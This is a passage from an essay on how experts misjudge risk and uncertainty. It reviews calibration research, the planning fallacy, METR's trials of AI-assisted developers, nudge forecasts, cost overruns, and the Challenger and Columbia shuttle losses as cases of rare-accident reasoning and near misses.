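One criticism is that the choice of questions can make people look overconfident. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposes that people answer such questions using cues that usually work. For instance, someone might assume that a food comes from the country most famous for eating it. That works for many foods, but quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A person whose confidence suits ordinary questions will look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions.

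*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) tested this by collecting results from 130 groups of participants. For 95 groups, the original researchers had chosen the questions themselves or had not explained how they chose them. For the other 35, they had drawn the questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of countries in the world.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
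|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

Participants were equally confident on selected and random questions, but they got more of the random ones right. Random questions were also easier on average, which might have explained the difference. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets, on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still higher for selected questions (10 points) than for random ones (5 points). Harvey (1997) also concluded that better selection of questions does not remove all overconfidence.

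This is more reassuring about experts who face a fair sample of familiar problems than about scientists judging a new experiment, which they often perform because it differs from earlier ones. If the experiment is an exception, cues that usually work may fail, as they do on a quiz.

The other criticism is that random error can look like overconfidence. Suppose an engineer judges 200 parts. Half of them have a 90% chance of passing a test and half have a 70% chance. She has no bias, but she mistakes 20 parts of each kind for the other. Of the 100 parts she labels 90%, 80 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 70% chance, so about 86 pass and she looks overconfident. Of the 100 she labels 70%, about 74 pass and she looks underconfident. Her average label is 80%, and 80% of all the parts pass.

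Sorting the parts by their real chances reverses the first result. The 100 parts with a 90% chance have an average label of 86%, so she now looks underconfident about the good parts. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found the same reversal in real data, with one method of analysis showing overconfidence and another underconfidence. They reproduced both results with a model that adds random variation to people's true judgements before they state them.

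Harvey objected that people who make this argument use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The argument also has a practical difficulty, because unbiased mistakes can still do harm when the probabilities are small. Suppose a safety officer with no tendency to play down danger judges 1,000 hazards that each have a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident this year and 1,000 that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, but gives 20 of each the other's label. The hazards labelled 1 in 1,000 will cause about three accidents instead of one, because the 20 mislabelled ones add two. The hazards labelled 1 in 10 will cause 98 accidents instead of 100, a difference nobody would notice.

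### Ranges, and what expertise adds

Overconfidence is much harder to explain away when people give ranges. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found much more overconfidence in people's ranges than in their choices between two answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points for the selected two-choice questions that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, but it is typically about 40 points when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer. Random error, tricky questions and a wish to give an informative answer may contribute to the 40-point gap, but their effects would have to be very large to account for all of it.

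In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested whether expertise helps. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers to 40 questions, half about the technology industry and half about the university. Each group was expert on one half and ignorant of the other, so differences in age or education could not easily be mistaken for effects of expertise.

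On questions whose answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the correct answer 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts knew more, and the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth. But their ranges were also narrower, so they missed the correct answer about as often as the novices did.

When the answers were quantities, such as numbers of students or sums of money, the experts did slightly better than the students, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because the students could not make their ranges wide enough for the technology questions, whose answers averaged more than 27 billion.

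In a second experiment, 136 other students saw the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They expected the experts' ranges to contain about 75% of the answers, far more than the actual 44%. Their prediction for novices, 48%, was nearly right. Similarly, a government that consults scientists will get better estimates than laypeople could give, but it may wrongly expect the margins around those estimates to be more reliable too.

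The professionals in this experiment answered questions about their field rather than doing their usual work. McKenzie and colleagues also describe studies of experts at tasks much closer to their jobs, with widely differing results. Currency experts predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and their 90% ranges contained only 40% to 56% of the actual rates, no better than those of well-informed novices. They could learn the outcome quickly and clearly, but exchange rates are very hard to predict. Auditors who estimated account balances did far better. Their 98% ranges contained 93% of the true values, and their 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide. The experimenters had trained the auditors in stating probabilities and let them revise their answers, so auditing experience may not be the only reason they did well.

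These results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Experts can give realistic ranges when the quantity is predictable and they have practised stating their uncertainty, as the auditors and weather forecasters had. Knowledge of a field does not seem to be enough, and neither does daily feedback on something unpredictable.

### Spills, equipment failures and unprecedented releases

Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that a scientist's judgment may deserve much more trust on some questions than on others, although their work did not cover laboratory accidents. The following example uses invented numbers. A virologist who has run the same laboratory for 20 years has to estimate three dangers.

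**Routine spills.** Her staff handle thousands of samples a year and spill about 50. She can predict how many they will spill next month, or which procedures will cause the most spills, and see within weeks whether she was right. If she writes down her predictions and her staff report spills honestly, she gets feedback much like a weather forecaster's. She gets no such feedback on exposures that nobody notices.

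If a virologist's laboratory has 20 safety cabinets and she thinks each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, she should expect about two failures in five years. If the real chance is 4%, she should expect about four. She could easily see two or three in either case, so she can't tell from her own experience whether she has underestimated the risk by half. A manufacturer that tracks 10,000 cabinets would see about 200 failures a year at 2% and 400 at 4%, so it could tell the two rates apart within a year. The virologist gets this feedback only if someone collects the records and shows them to her, and it applies to her laboratory only if she uses and maintains the cabinets as others do.

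She now wants to alter a virus in a way that nobody has tried, and she has to estimate the chance that it will escape and spread. She has no earlier cases to count. As with any very unlikely leak, she would learn almost nothing about the accuracy of her estimate from an uneventful result. If the virus does escape, the feedback comes too late to prevent the harm.

She can break the third problem into parts, a feature Shanteau associated with good judgement. An escape might require a spill, a failed cabinet and an infected worker who goes home, and she may have good figures for the first two. But she also has to judge whether one fault could cause several of these failures at once, whether she has thought of every route out of the building, and how the altered virus would behave. Predicting spills for years has given her no feedback on these questions, though it may well have made her feel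 sure of her judgement.

An outside reviewer would have no record of predicting such releases either. The reviewer might have less reason to want the experiment to go ahead and might know of failures in other laboratories, but would have just as little feedback on the unprecedented part of the estimate.

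## Optimism about one's own projects

Unlike overprecision, which can lead to errors in either direction, optimism about their own projects should tend to make scientists underestimate the dangers. Psychologists have proposed two ways this could happen. People may believe that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, and they may plan from the steps they can picture while ignoring how similar projects went.

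### Safer than average

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Any one student may really have been less likely than others to get a stomach ulcer, for example, but the students as a group were too optimistic, because their true chances couldn't on average be better than their classmates'.

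Harris and Hahn (2011) replied that unbiased people can produce this pattern for purely statistical reasons. Their objection matters most when the event is rare, as a serious laboratory accident is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 laboratories. In 95 of them the chance of a serious accident this year is 1%, and in the other five it is 21%, so the average is 2%. If every director knows the true figures, 95 of the 100 will correctly say that their laboratory is safer than average.

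This alone doesn't have to mislead a researcher who asks for percentages, because the directors' answers will average 2%, the true figure. But suppose she asks for a rating from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 directors with half the average risk might answer −1. The other five have more than ten times the average risk, but they can't answer above +3. The mean answer is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8. The researcher expected a mean of zero from unbiased people, so she concludes that the directors are optimistic.

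Small samples cause a similar problem. If she surveys only ten of the laboratories, she has a 58% chance of missing all five dangerous ones. Everyone in her sample will then claim, again correctly, to be safer than average.

Defenders of Weinstein's conclusion can reply that the objection applies only to rare events, so it can't explain away optimism about common ones. But people tend to rate themselves more likely than average to suffer common misfortunes, and less likely than average to enjoy rare good luck, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of optimism. One explanation is that they think about their own chances and forget other people's. Asked about something rare, they think "that probably won't happen to me" and answer "below average", whether the event is good or bad. This is a real error, unlike the statistical illusion in the example, but it isn't wishful thinking. In *Unrealistic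 comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) looked for a bias that comes from what people want to be true and found no evidence of one.

Comparing people's estimates of their own risk with the actual risk is a better test of optimism than comparing them with their estimates for others, and it can give the opposite result. The magazine Nautilus describes a study in which people thought they were safer from tornadoes than others were, yet put their own risk at a little over 1 in 10, more than ten times the real figure. A laboratory director could likewise think his laboratory is safer than its rivals and still overestimate its chance of an accident. Comparative ratings are therefore weak evidence that scientists underestimate danger.

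### Planning from the inside

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in the 1970s. People usually plan a project by picturing the steps, estimating how long each will take and adding up the times, which Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. Taking the outside view means asking how long similar projects took.

The inside view produces optimism even if the planner judges every step sensibly. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all ten finish on time is only about 35%, but a planner who looks at the steps one by one sees nothing to worry about. She also leaves out events that belong to no step, such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a colleague's illness. Each is unlikely, but there are many such events, and nearly all of them would delay the project.

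Kahneman's favourite example of optimism about one's own projects was a school textbook on judgement and decision making that he helped write. The team's members privately estimated that they would need another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curriculums, how similar teams had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's, but had not thought it relevant until Kahneman asked. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Forecasting from similar past projects is now a standard remedy for this optimism.

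Kahneman chose this case because the estimate was wrong, so a test that collects many forecasts in advance is better evidence.

### Software developers and AI tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a test on software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 people who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none.

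The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 24% saving they expected. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, but they misjudged how much a particular method helped them.

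Surprisingly, using the tools did not correct the developers, even though they recorded their times on tasks averaging two hours. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Similarly, laboratory staff who adopt a new precaution can't see how many accidents they would have had without it.

Becker and colleagues also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a 39% saving and the machine-learning experts 38%. Neither group had a stake in the projects, but their predictions were less accurate than the developers'. Self-interest therefore can't be the whole explanation, and relying on these independent experts to correct the developers' forecasts would have made the forecasts worse.

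In an earlier trial, programmers made the opposite error and underestimated how much AI helped them. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had programmers write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues give the speed-up as 56%. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the programmers estimated it at only about 35%. One possible explanation is that people expect a moderate benefit on every task, which is too low for easy, self-contained tasks and too high for large, complicated projects like those in METR's trial.

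### METR's later findings

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

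TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers may therefore have had some ability to predict where AI would help.

More recent measurements point to larger gains. In a small trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using a newer AI model with people using an older one. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the whole company. Its main estimate, as reported in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice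 its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. None of these figures measures how well users judge the help they get from AI.

The closest recent source is a survey by METR (2026), which asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed especially large gains in value, found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, learning about other people's errors may reduce one's own, but METR holds this explanation only weakly and also considered that its staff might have overcorrected.

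A large claim about speed may be correct, because AI also changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on her usual work and one hour using AI to build a chart that would have taken her 17 hours by hand. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 24 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI made her three times as fast. But if the chart is of little use, she has produced little more of value than on an ordinary day. METR (2026) argues for this reason that speed-ups on the tasks people do once they have AI should be at least as large as gains in value, which should be at least as large as speed-ups on the tasks they did before. This explains some of the high figures in surveys. It can't easily explain the error in the 2025 trial, because developers there listed their tasks before they knew which ones they could use AI for.

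### Behavioural scientists who forecast experiments

A larger body of evidence concerns scientists' expectations of success. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analyses five studies in which 640 professionals predicted the results of experiments in their own field. Three of the studies were about nudges, small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do. The table compares the average prediction with the result.

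| What the experts predicted | Experts | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits due to a nudge | 90 practitioners | 2.5 a week | About 1 every six weeks |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people due to text messages | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Increase in a desired behaviour in trials by US nudge units | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 percentage points | 1.61 percentage points |
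| Points lost in a typing task (out of about 2,000) when payment came two weeks late | 213 economists | 71 | 25 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding would replicate | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

All five errors are in the same direction. In the gym study, the experts significantly overestimated the effect of every one of the 53 nudges. In all three nudge studies, predicting that no nudge would have any effect would have been more accurate than the experts' predictions.

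Experience may help a little. In the study of nudge units, people who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, about 1.4 points less than people who had run none. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the experienced group's overestimate probably was not. A scientist who runs six trials has only six results to learn from, often months apart.

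Bowen warns that the questions may have been unusually hard, since scientists tend to study things whose answers aren't obvious. Hard questions would explain large errors, but not why nearly all of them were in the same direction. He suggests that the experts concentrated on the treatment and forgot everything else. In the gym study, one nudge was telling people they were "gritty". An expert can easily imagine that message working, and may not think of the work schedules, bad moods and bad weather that determine whether people go to the gym over the next four weeks. This is much like the inside view, in which a planner pictures the plan but not what might interrupt it.

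Another possible reason is that journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. An expert who took the outside view and judged a new nudge by the published record of earlier ones would then still expect too much, because that record would be missing failures.

The experts were mostly forecasting other people's experiments, so their forecasts show optimism about a field more than about their own work. They might have been more optimistic about experiments they had designed themselves, or less optimistic because they knew the weaknesses of their designs.

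### Cost and time overruns

Large engineering projects provide a long record of people's forecasts about their own work. In 2014, the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and two colleagues compared the planned and actual costs of 180 nuclear reactors and found that, on average, the reactors had cost more than twice the original estimate. Big scientific instruments can also run late and over budget. In 2009, NASA planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2014, at a total cost of about $5 billion. It launched at the end of 2021, and the cost had risen to almost $10 billion. By 2009 the agency had been working on the telescope for more than a decade, so inexperience with the project is a weak explanation for the error.

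Reactor delays and overruns are clearly more common than early finishes and savings. If engineers' errors were unbiased, the two would be about equally common. But an overrun doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the cost. A contractor or an agency may know that a project will cost $10 billion and say $5 billion, because nobody would approve it at the true price. Better forecasting methods would not stop this kind of deception. The design may also change after the estimate. Regulators have sometimes demanded extra safety features during construction, which made the reactor safer but more expensive.

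The METR trial and Bowen's studies are smaller and less dramatic than the record of overruns, but they are better evidence of honest error. The developers and behavioural scientists were not bidding for a contract, so they had nothing to gain from a low estimate.

### From optimism about success to optimism about safety

These studies measured people's forecasts of time, money or success, not their estimates of how likely they were to cause harm. A critic who cites them to dispute a virologist's estimate of danger has to assume that the virologist makes the same kind of error when estimating the risk of accidents.

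A good argument for this assumption is that scientists often estimate the chance of an accident by listing the ways it could happen, and missing some makes the estimate too low, just as forgetting possible delays makes a project's planned finish too early. Suppose a scientist thinks of four routes by which a virus could leave her laboratory, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000, and adds them up to get 1 in 1,000. If ten similar laboratories have each run for 20 years and had two escapes between them, the outside view suggests a yearly chance closer to 1 in 100.

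But she could also have overestimated the four routes she did think of. People exaggerate many unlikely dangers that they can picture vividly, and safety staff picture accidents as part of their job, whereas someone planning a project pictures it going well. The two habits push estimates of risk in opposite directions, and the studies of schedules don't show which is stronger.

Scientists who are optimistic about a method may also overestimate its dangers. A biologist who overestimates how much a mutation will change a virus may overestimate both the scientific value of the experiment and the risk. The same could happen in AI research, where one danger is that AI systems will greatly speed up the development of more powerful ones. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided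 little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If staff overestimated how much AI helped them, their answers would have made this danger look greater.

Optimism about a schedule can create danger even when scientists have correctly judged the risks of the project they planned. A team that has promised too much falls behind and is tempted to skip a test or put off a repair, which can make the work more dangerous than planned.

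Studies of how scientists rate their own objectivity are closer to laboratory work, but they don't measure harm either. In principle, researchers could test for optimism about harm directly by asking the directors of 500 laboratories each January for the percentage chance that their laboratory will have a reportable accident that year, then counting the laboratories that have one by December. If the estimates added up to an expected 10 laboratories with accidents and 25 had them, the directors would have been too optimistic as a group. Harris and Hahn's objection would not apply, because the sum of accurate estimates should match the count however unevenly the risk is spread. The test would need honest accident reports, and it would cover only the kinds of accident that are common enough to count.

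## Rare accidents and the record of past successes

A laboratory that cites its lack of serious accidents as evidence that its work is safe is relying on weak evidence if such accidents are rare. Johnson quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic, who wrote that the worst harms of modern technologies are "not well suited to management by trial-and-error learning", because they are rare and often delayed.

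The best-documented example is the Space Shuttle, which NASA flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape through a joint.

### What 24 safe flights can show

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of ending in the loss of the shuttle, and that one flight's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)²⁴.

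| True chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

A statistician can take the highest loss rate reasonably consistent with the record to be the rate at which 24 safe flights would happen only 5% of the time. That rate is about 12%, so after 24 successes NASA could rule out a loss rate of one in five but not one in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of safe flights gives nearly the same limit. By that rule, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to lower the limit to 1 in 100, and about 300,000, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to lower it to 1 in 100,000.

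A single loss is much more informative than 24 safe flights. If someone thinks the true loss rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, with equal probability, 24 safe flights should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%. A loss on the 25th flight should then make her 99.9% sure of the higher rate.

Even this calculation may give too much weight to a clean record, because it assumes the next flight is like the earlier ones. NASA launched *Challenger* in unusually cold weather, despite engineers' concerns.

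### The managers' estimate and the engineers'

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

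Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for safety at the launch range, had judged the risk by the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures came from new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle also had two boosters, either of which could fail.

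NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The phrase comes from a 1985 document about the safety of launching plutonium power supplies on the shuttle, so an error in the estimate could have endangered the public as well as the crew.

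By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one flight in 68. The 110 flights after *Challenger* are a fairer test of the two estimates than the full record, because Feynman talked to the engineers after that accident, which may have made them more pessimistic. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, NASA should have expected to lose about one more shuttle, and it lost one. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing any was about 1 in 900. One loss is very hard to reconcile with the managers' figure, but it doesn't establish the engineers' figure, since it fits any rate from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 20, and NASA had also altered the shuttle in the meantime.

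The engineers were experts too, and they knew the hardware better than the managers did. The shuttle therefore suggests that an organisation can have a realistic estimate of risk and still act on a different one, but it is poor evidence that technical experts underestimate the dangers of their own work.

The engineers did not all agree, however. For the three liquid-fuel main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA never lost a shuttle because of its main engines, but even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, it would have had about a 26% chance of no such losses over 135 flights, so the flight record can't show which estimate was closest.

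Feynman estimated the risk from the engines' running time, including ground tests. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before he added the problems that engineers already knew about. The estimate is rough, but it is based on actual failures, and a record of safe flights contains none.

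Feynman was not sure the managers believed their own number. They might have given it to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or believed it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Plous raises the same doubt in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* and concludes that controlled experiments are more persuasive evidence of overconfidence than cases like this one.

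### Rare events that people have never met

People who judge a danger by their own experience often underestimate it, even if they reason well. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked. Each press showed one random outcome of that button's gamble. They then chose one of the two gambles to play for real money.

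In one choice, which resembles a decision about a hazard, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled it. The pattern was similar for rare prizes. Given a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points or a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the readers but only 12% of the samplers chose the larger prize. People acted as if they gave rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learned from experience.

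The main reason is that the samplers often hadn't seen the rare event. They typically pressed the two buttons only 15 times in total. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event. On average they will see it twice, but 392 of them will see it once or never, and only 323 will see it three times or more. In the choice between losses, all 12 students who drew the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

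Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that unrepresentative samples explain almost the whole result and that the students had no special tendency to neglect rare events. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The students' estimates closely matched the frequencies they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97, but the samples themselves were unrepresentative.

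A larger review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), supports most of this argument. It combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When one option was risky and the other safe, the choices of people who read the odds differed by about 20 percentage points from those of people who learned by sampling outcomes, and the difference grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, the difference was much smaller. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of the trials where people chose how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome. But some difference remained when researchers had practically eliminated sampling error.

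Fox and Hadar's explanation matters for hazardous research because it requires no bias. Suppose that 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. After 20 years, about 82 will have had none. The 100 records combined give roughly the right rate. But if each director looks only at his own record, 82 will think the danger is lower than it is, and the other 18 will put it at 5% a year or more. If accidents also close laboratories or end careers, most directors still available to give an opinion will have clean records.

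Hertwig and colleagues point out that doctors can read that a childhood vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000, but have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. Parents may have only the statistic. Similarly, a virologist can read accident reports but has also worked thousands of days without an accident, while the laboratory's neighbours have only the reports. The virologist and the neighbours could therefore react differently to the same figures even if neither had a stake in the answer.

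When people know the stated odds and also see the outcomes of their choices, the outcomes may influence them more. In one kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and see the result each time. At first they tend to prefer the sure loss, but within five rounds they tend to favour the gamble.

A scientist planning an experiment that nobody has tried has no relevant record and must rely on a description, such as a safety report. These studies suggest that she would then give a rare disaster too much weight. But she may also feel at ease because of her years of other work, a possibility the studies did not test. The studies also differed greatly from a laboratory catastrophe, since each point was worth two cents and the rarest event in the 2004 study had a probability of 2.5%.

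### Near misses

Near misses can show scientists that a disaster is possible before one happens, but only if people count them as warnings. Feynman argued that if the space shuttle's true risk was high, its flights would show troubles and near failures, and he thought they had done so.

Suppose the staff of a laboratory think its yearly chance of a leak is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Half of all leaks would hurt someone, depending on the wind. Their estimate of the chance that a leak will hurt someone next year should be 2.75%. Then a leak occurs, but the wind carries it away from the town and nobody is hurt. If they take account of the leak, their estimate should rise to about 4.6%. If they count the year only as one without injuries, their estimate will fall slightly, to 2.7%.

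Experiments suggest that people tend to treat near-misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some participants read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, others that the mission had succeeded only by luck, and others that it had failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. Because NASA staff took part, this is some of the most direct experimental evidence about people who do hazardous technical work, although they were judging someone else's decisions.

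In further experiments, participants who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who didn't. This could be good reasoning, because if scientists know how often leaks occur and are unsure only whether their filters will hold, a leak that the filters stop is evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability of disaster they would calculate. They suggest that the feeling comes from quickly associating a good outcome with safety, while the calculation follows rules. If so, a scientist could state a sound probability of disaster and still take a risk that she would have refused before the near miss.

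*Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes studies of hurricanes and floods in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. Pilots may have a similar problem. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports research on outcome bias in how pilots view close calls. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

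The security writer Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate future danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Management can influence which view people take. The trade magazine Design World describes a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The study was not an experiment, so other things may have changed along with the leaders' emphasis.

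### How NASA came to accept the faults

Before both shuttle accidents, NASA had years of warning from faults that had not yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who compares the two accidents in *System Effects*, called the process by which NASA staff came to see such faults as acceptable "normalization of deviance". It begins when a part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers study the fault, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and fly again. When the shuttle returns safely, they take the flight as support for their analysis. They then expect the fault, and judge the next one against it instead of against the original design.

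The O-rings show how this can look like careful engineering. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, but hot gas burned into them on several flights, once to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so they could not know that it would stop at a third.

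Vaughan gives several reasons why the warnings did not alarm people. When a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, engineers became convinced that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents happened under such unusual conditions that nobody expected them to recur. Other faults occurred so often that people took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. The shuttle also had anomalies on every mission, so an eroded ring did not stand out as it does in an accident report.

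Pressure to launch also played a part, because NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding. NASA stopped flying when engineers found a fault that was clearly about to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Senior managers knew about the faults but relied on the project teams' analysis of how serious the faults were, so reviewers at each level tended to confirm the judgement they received from below.

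In Vaughan's account, engineers also accepted the erosion, flight after flight, which is in tension with Feynman's contrast between realistic engineers and managers who believed in a fantasy. Both descriptions could be true. An engineer may put the overall risk at 1 in 100 and still approve each fault he reviews, because no single fault seems likely to cause a disaster.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and that foam had come off on most of them. Managers believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, and they held to this belief despite engineers' concerns while *Columbia* was still in orbit.

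By then, shuttles had returned safely 111 times. Even if debris had damaged the shuttle on every one of those flights, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the chance of losing a shuttle to debris at about 2.7% per flight, or 1 in 37. The managers' run of successes was much longer than their predecessors' in 1986, but it still could not justify their confidence.

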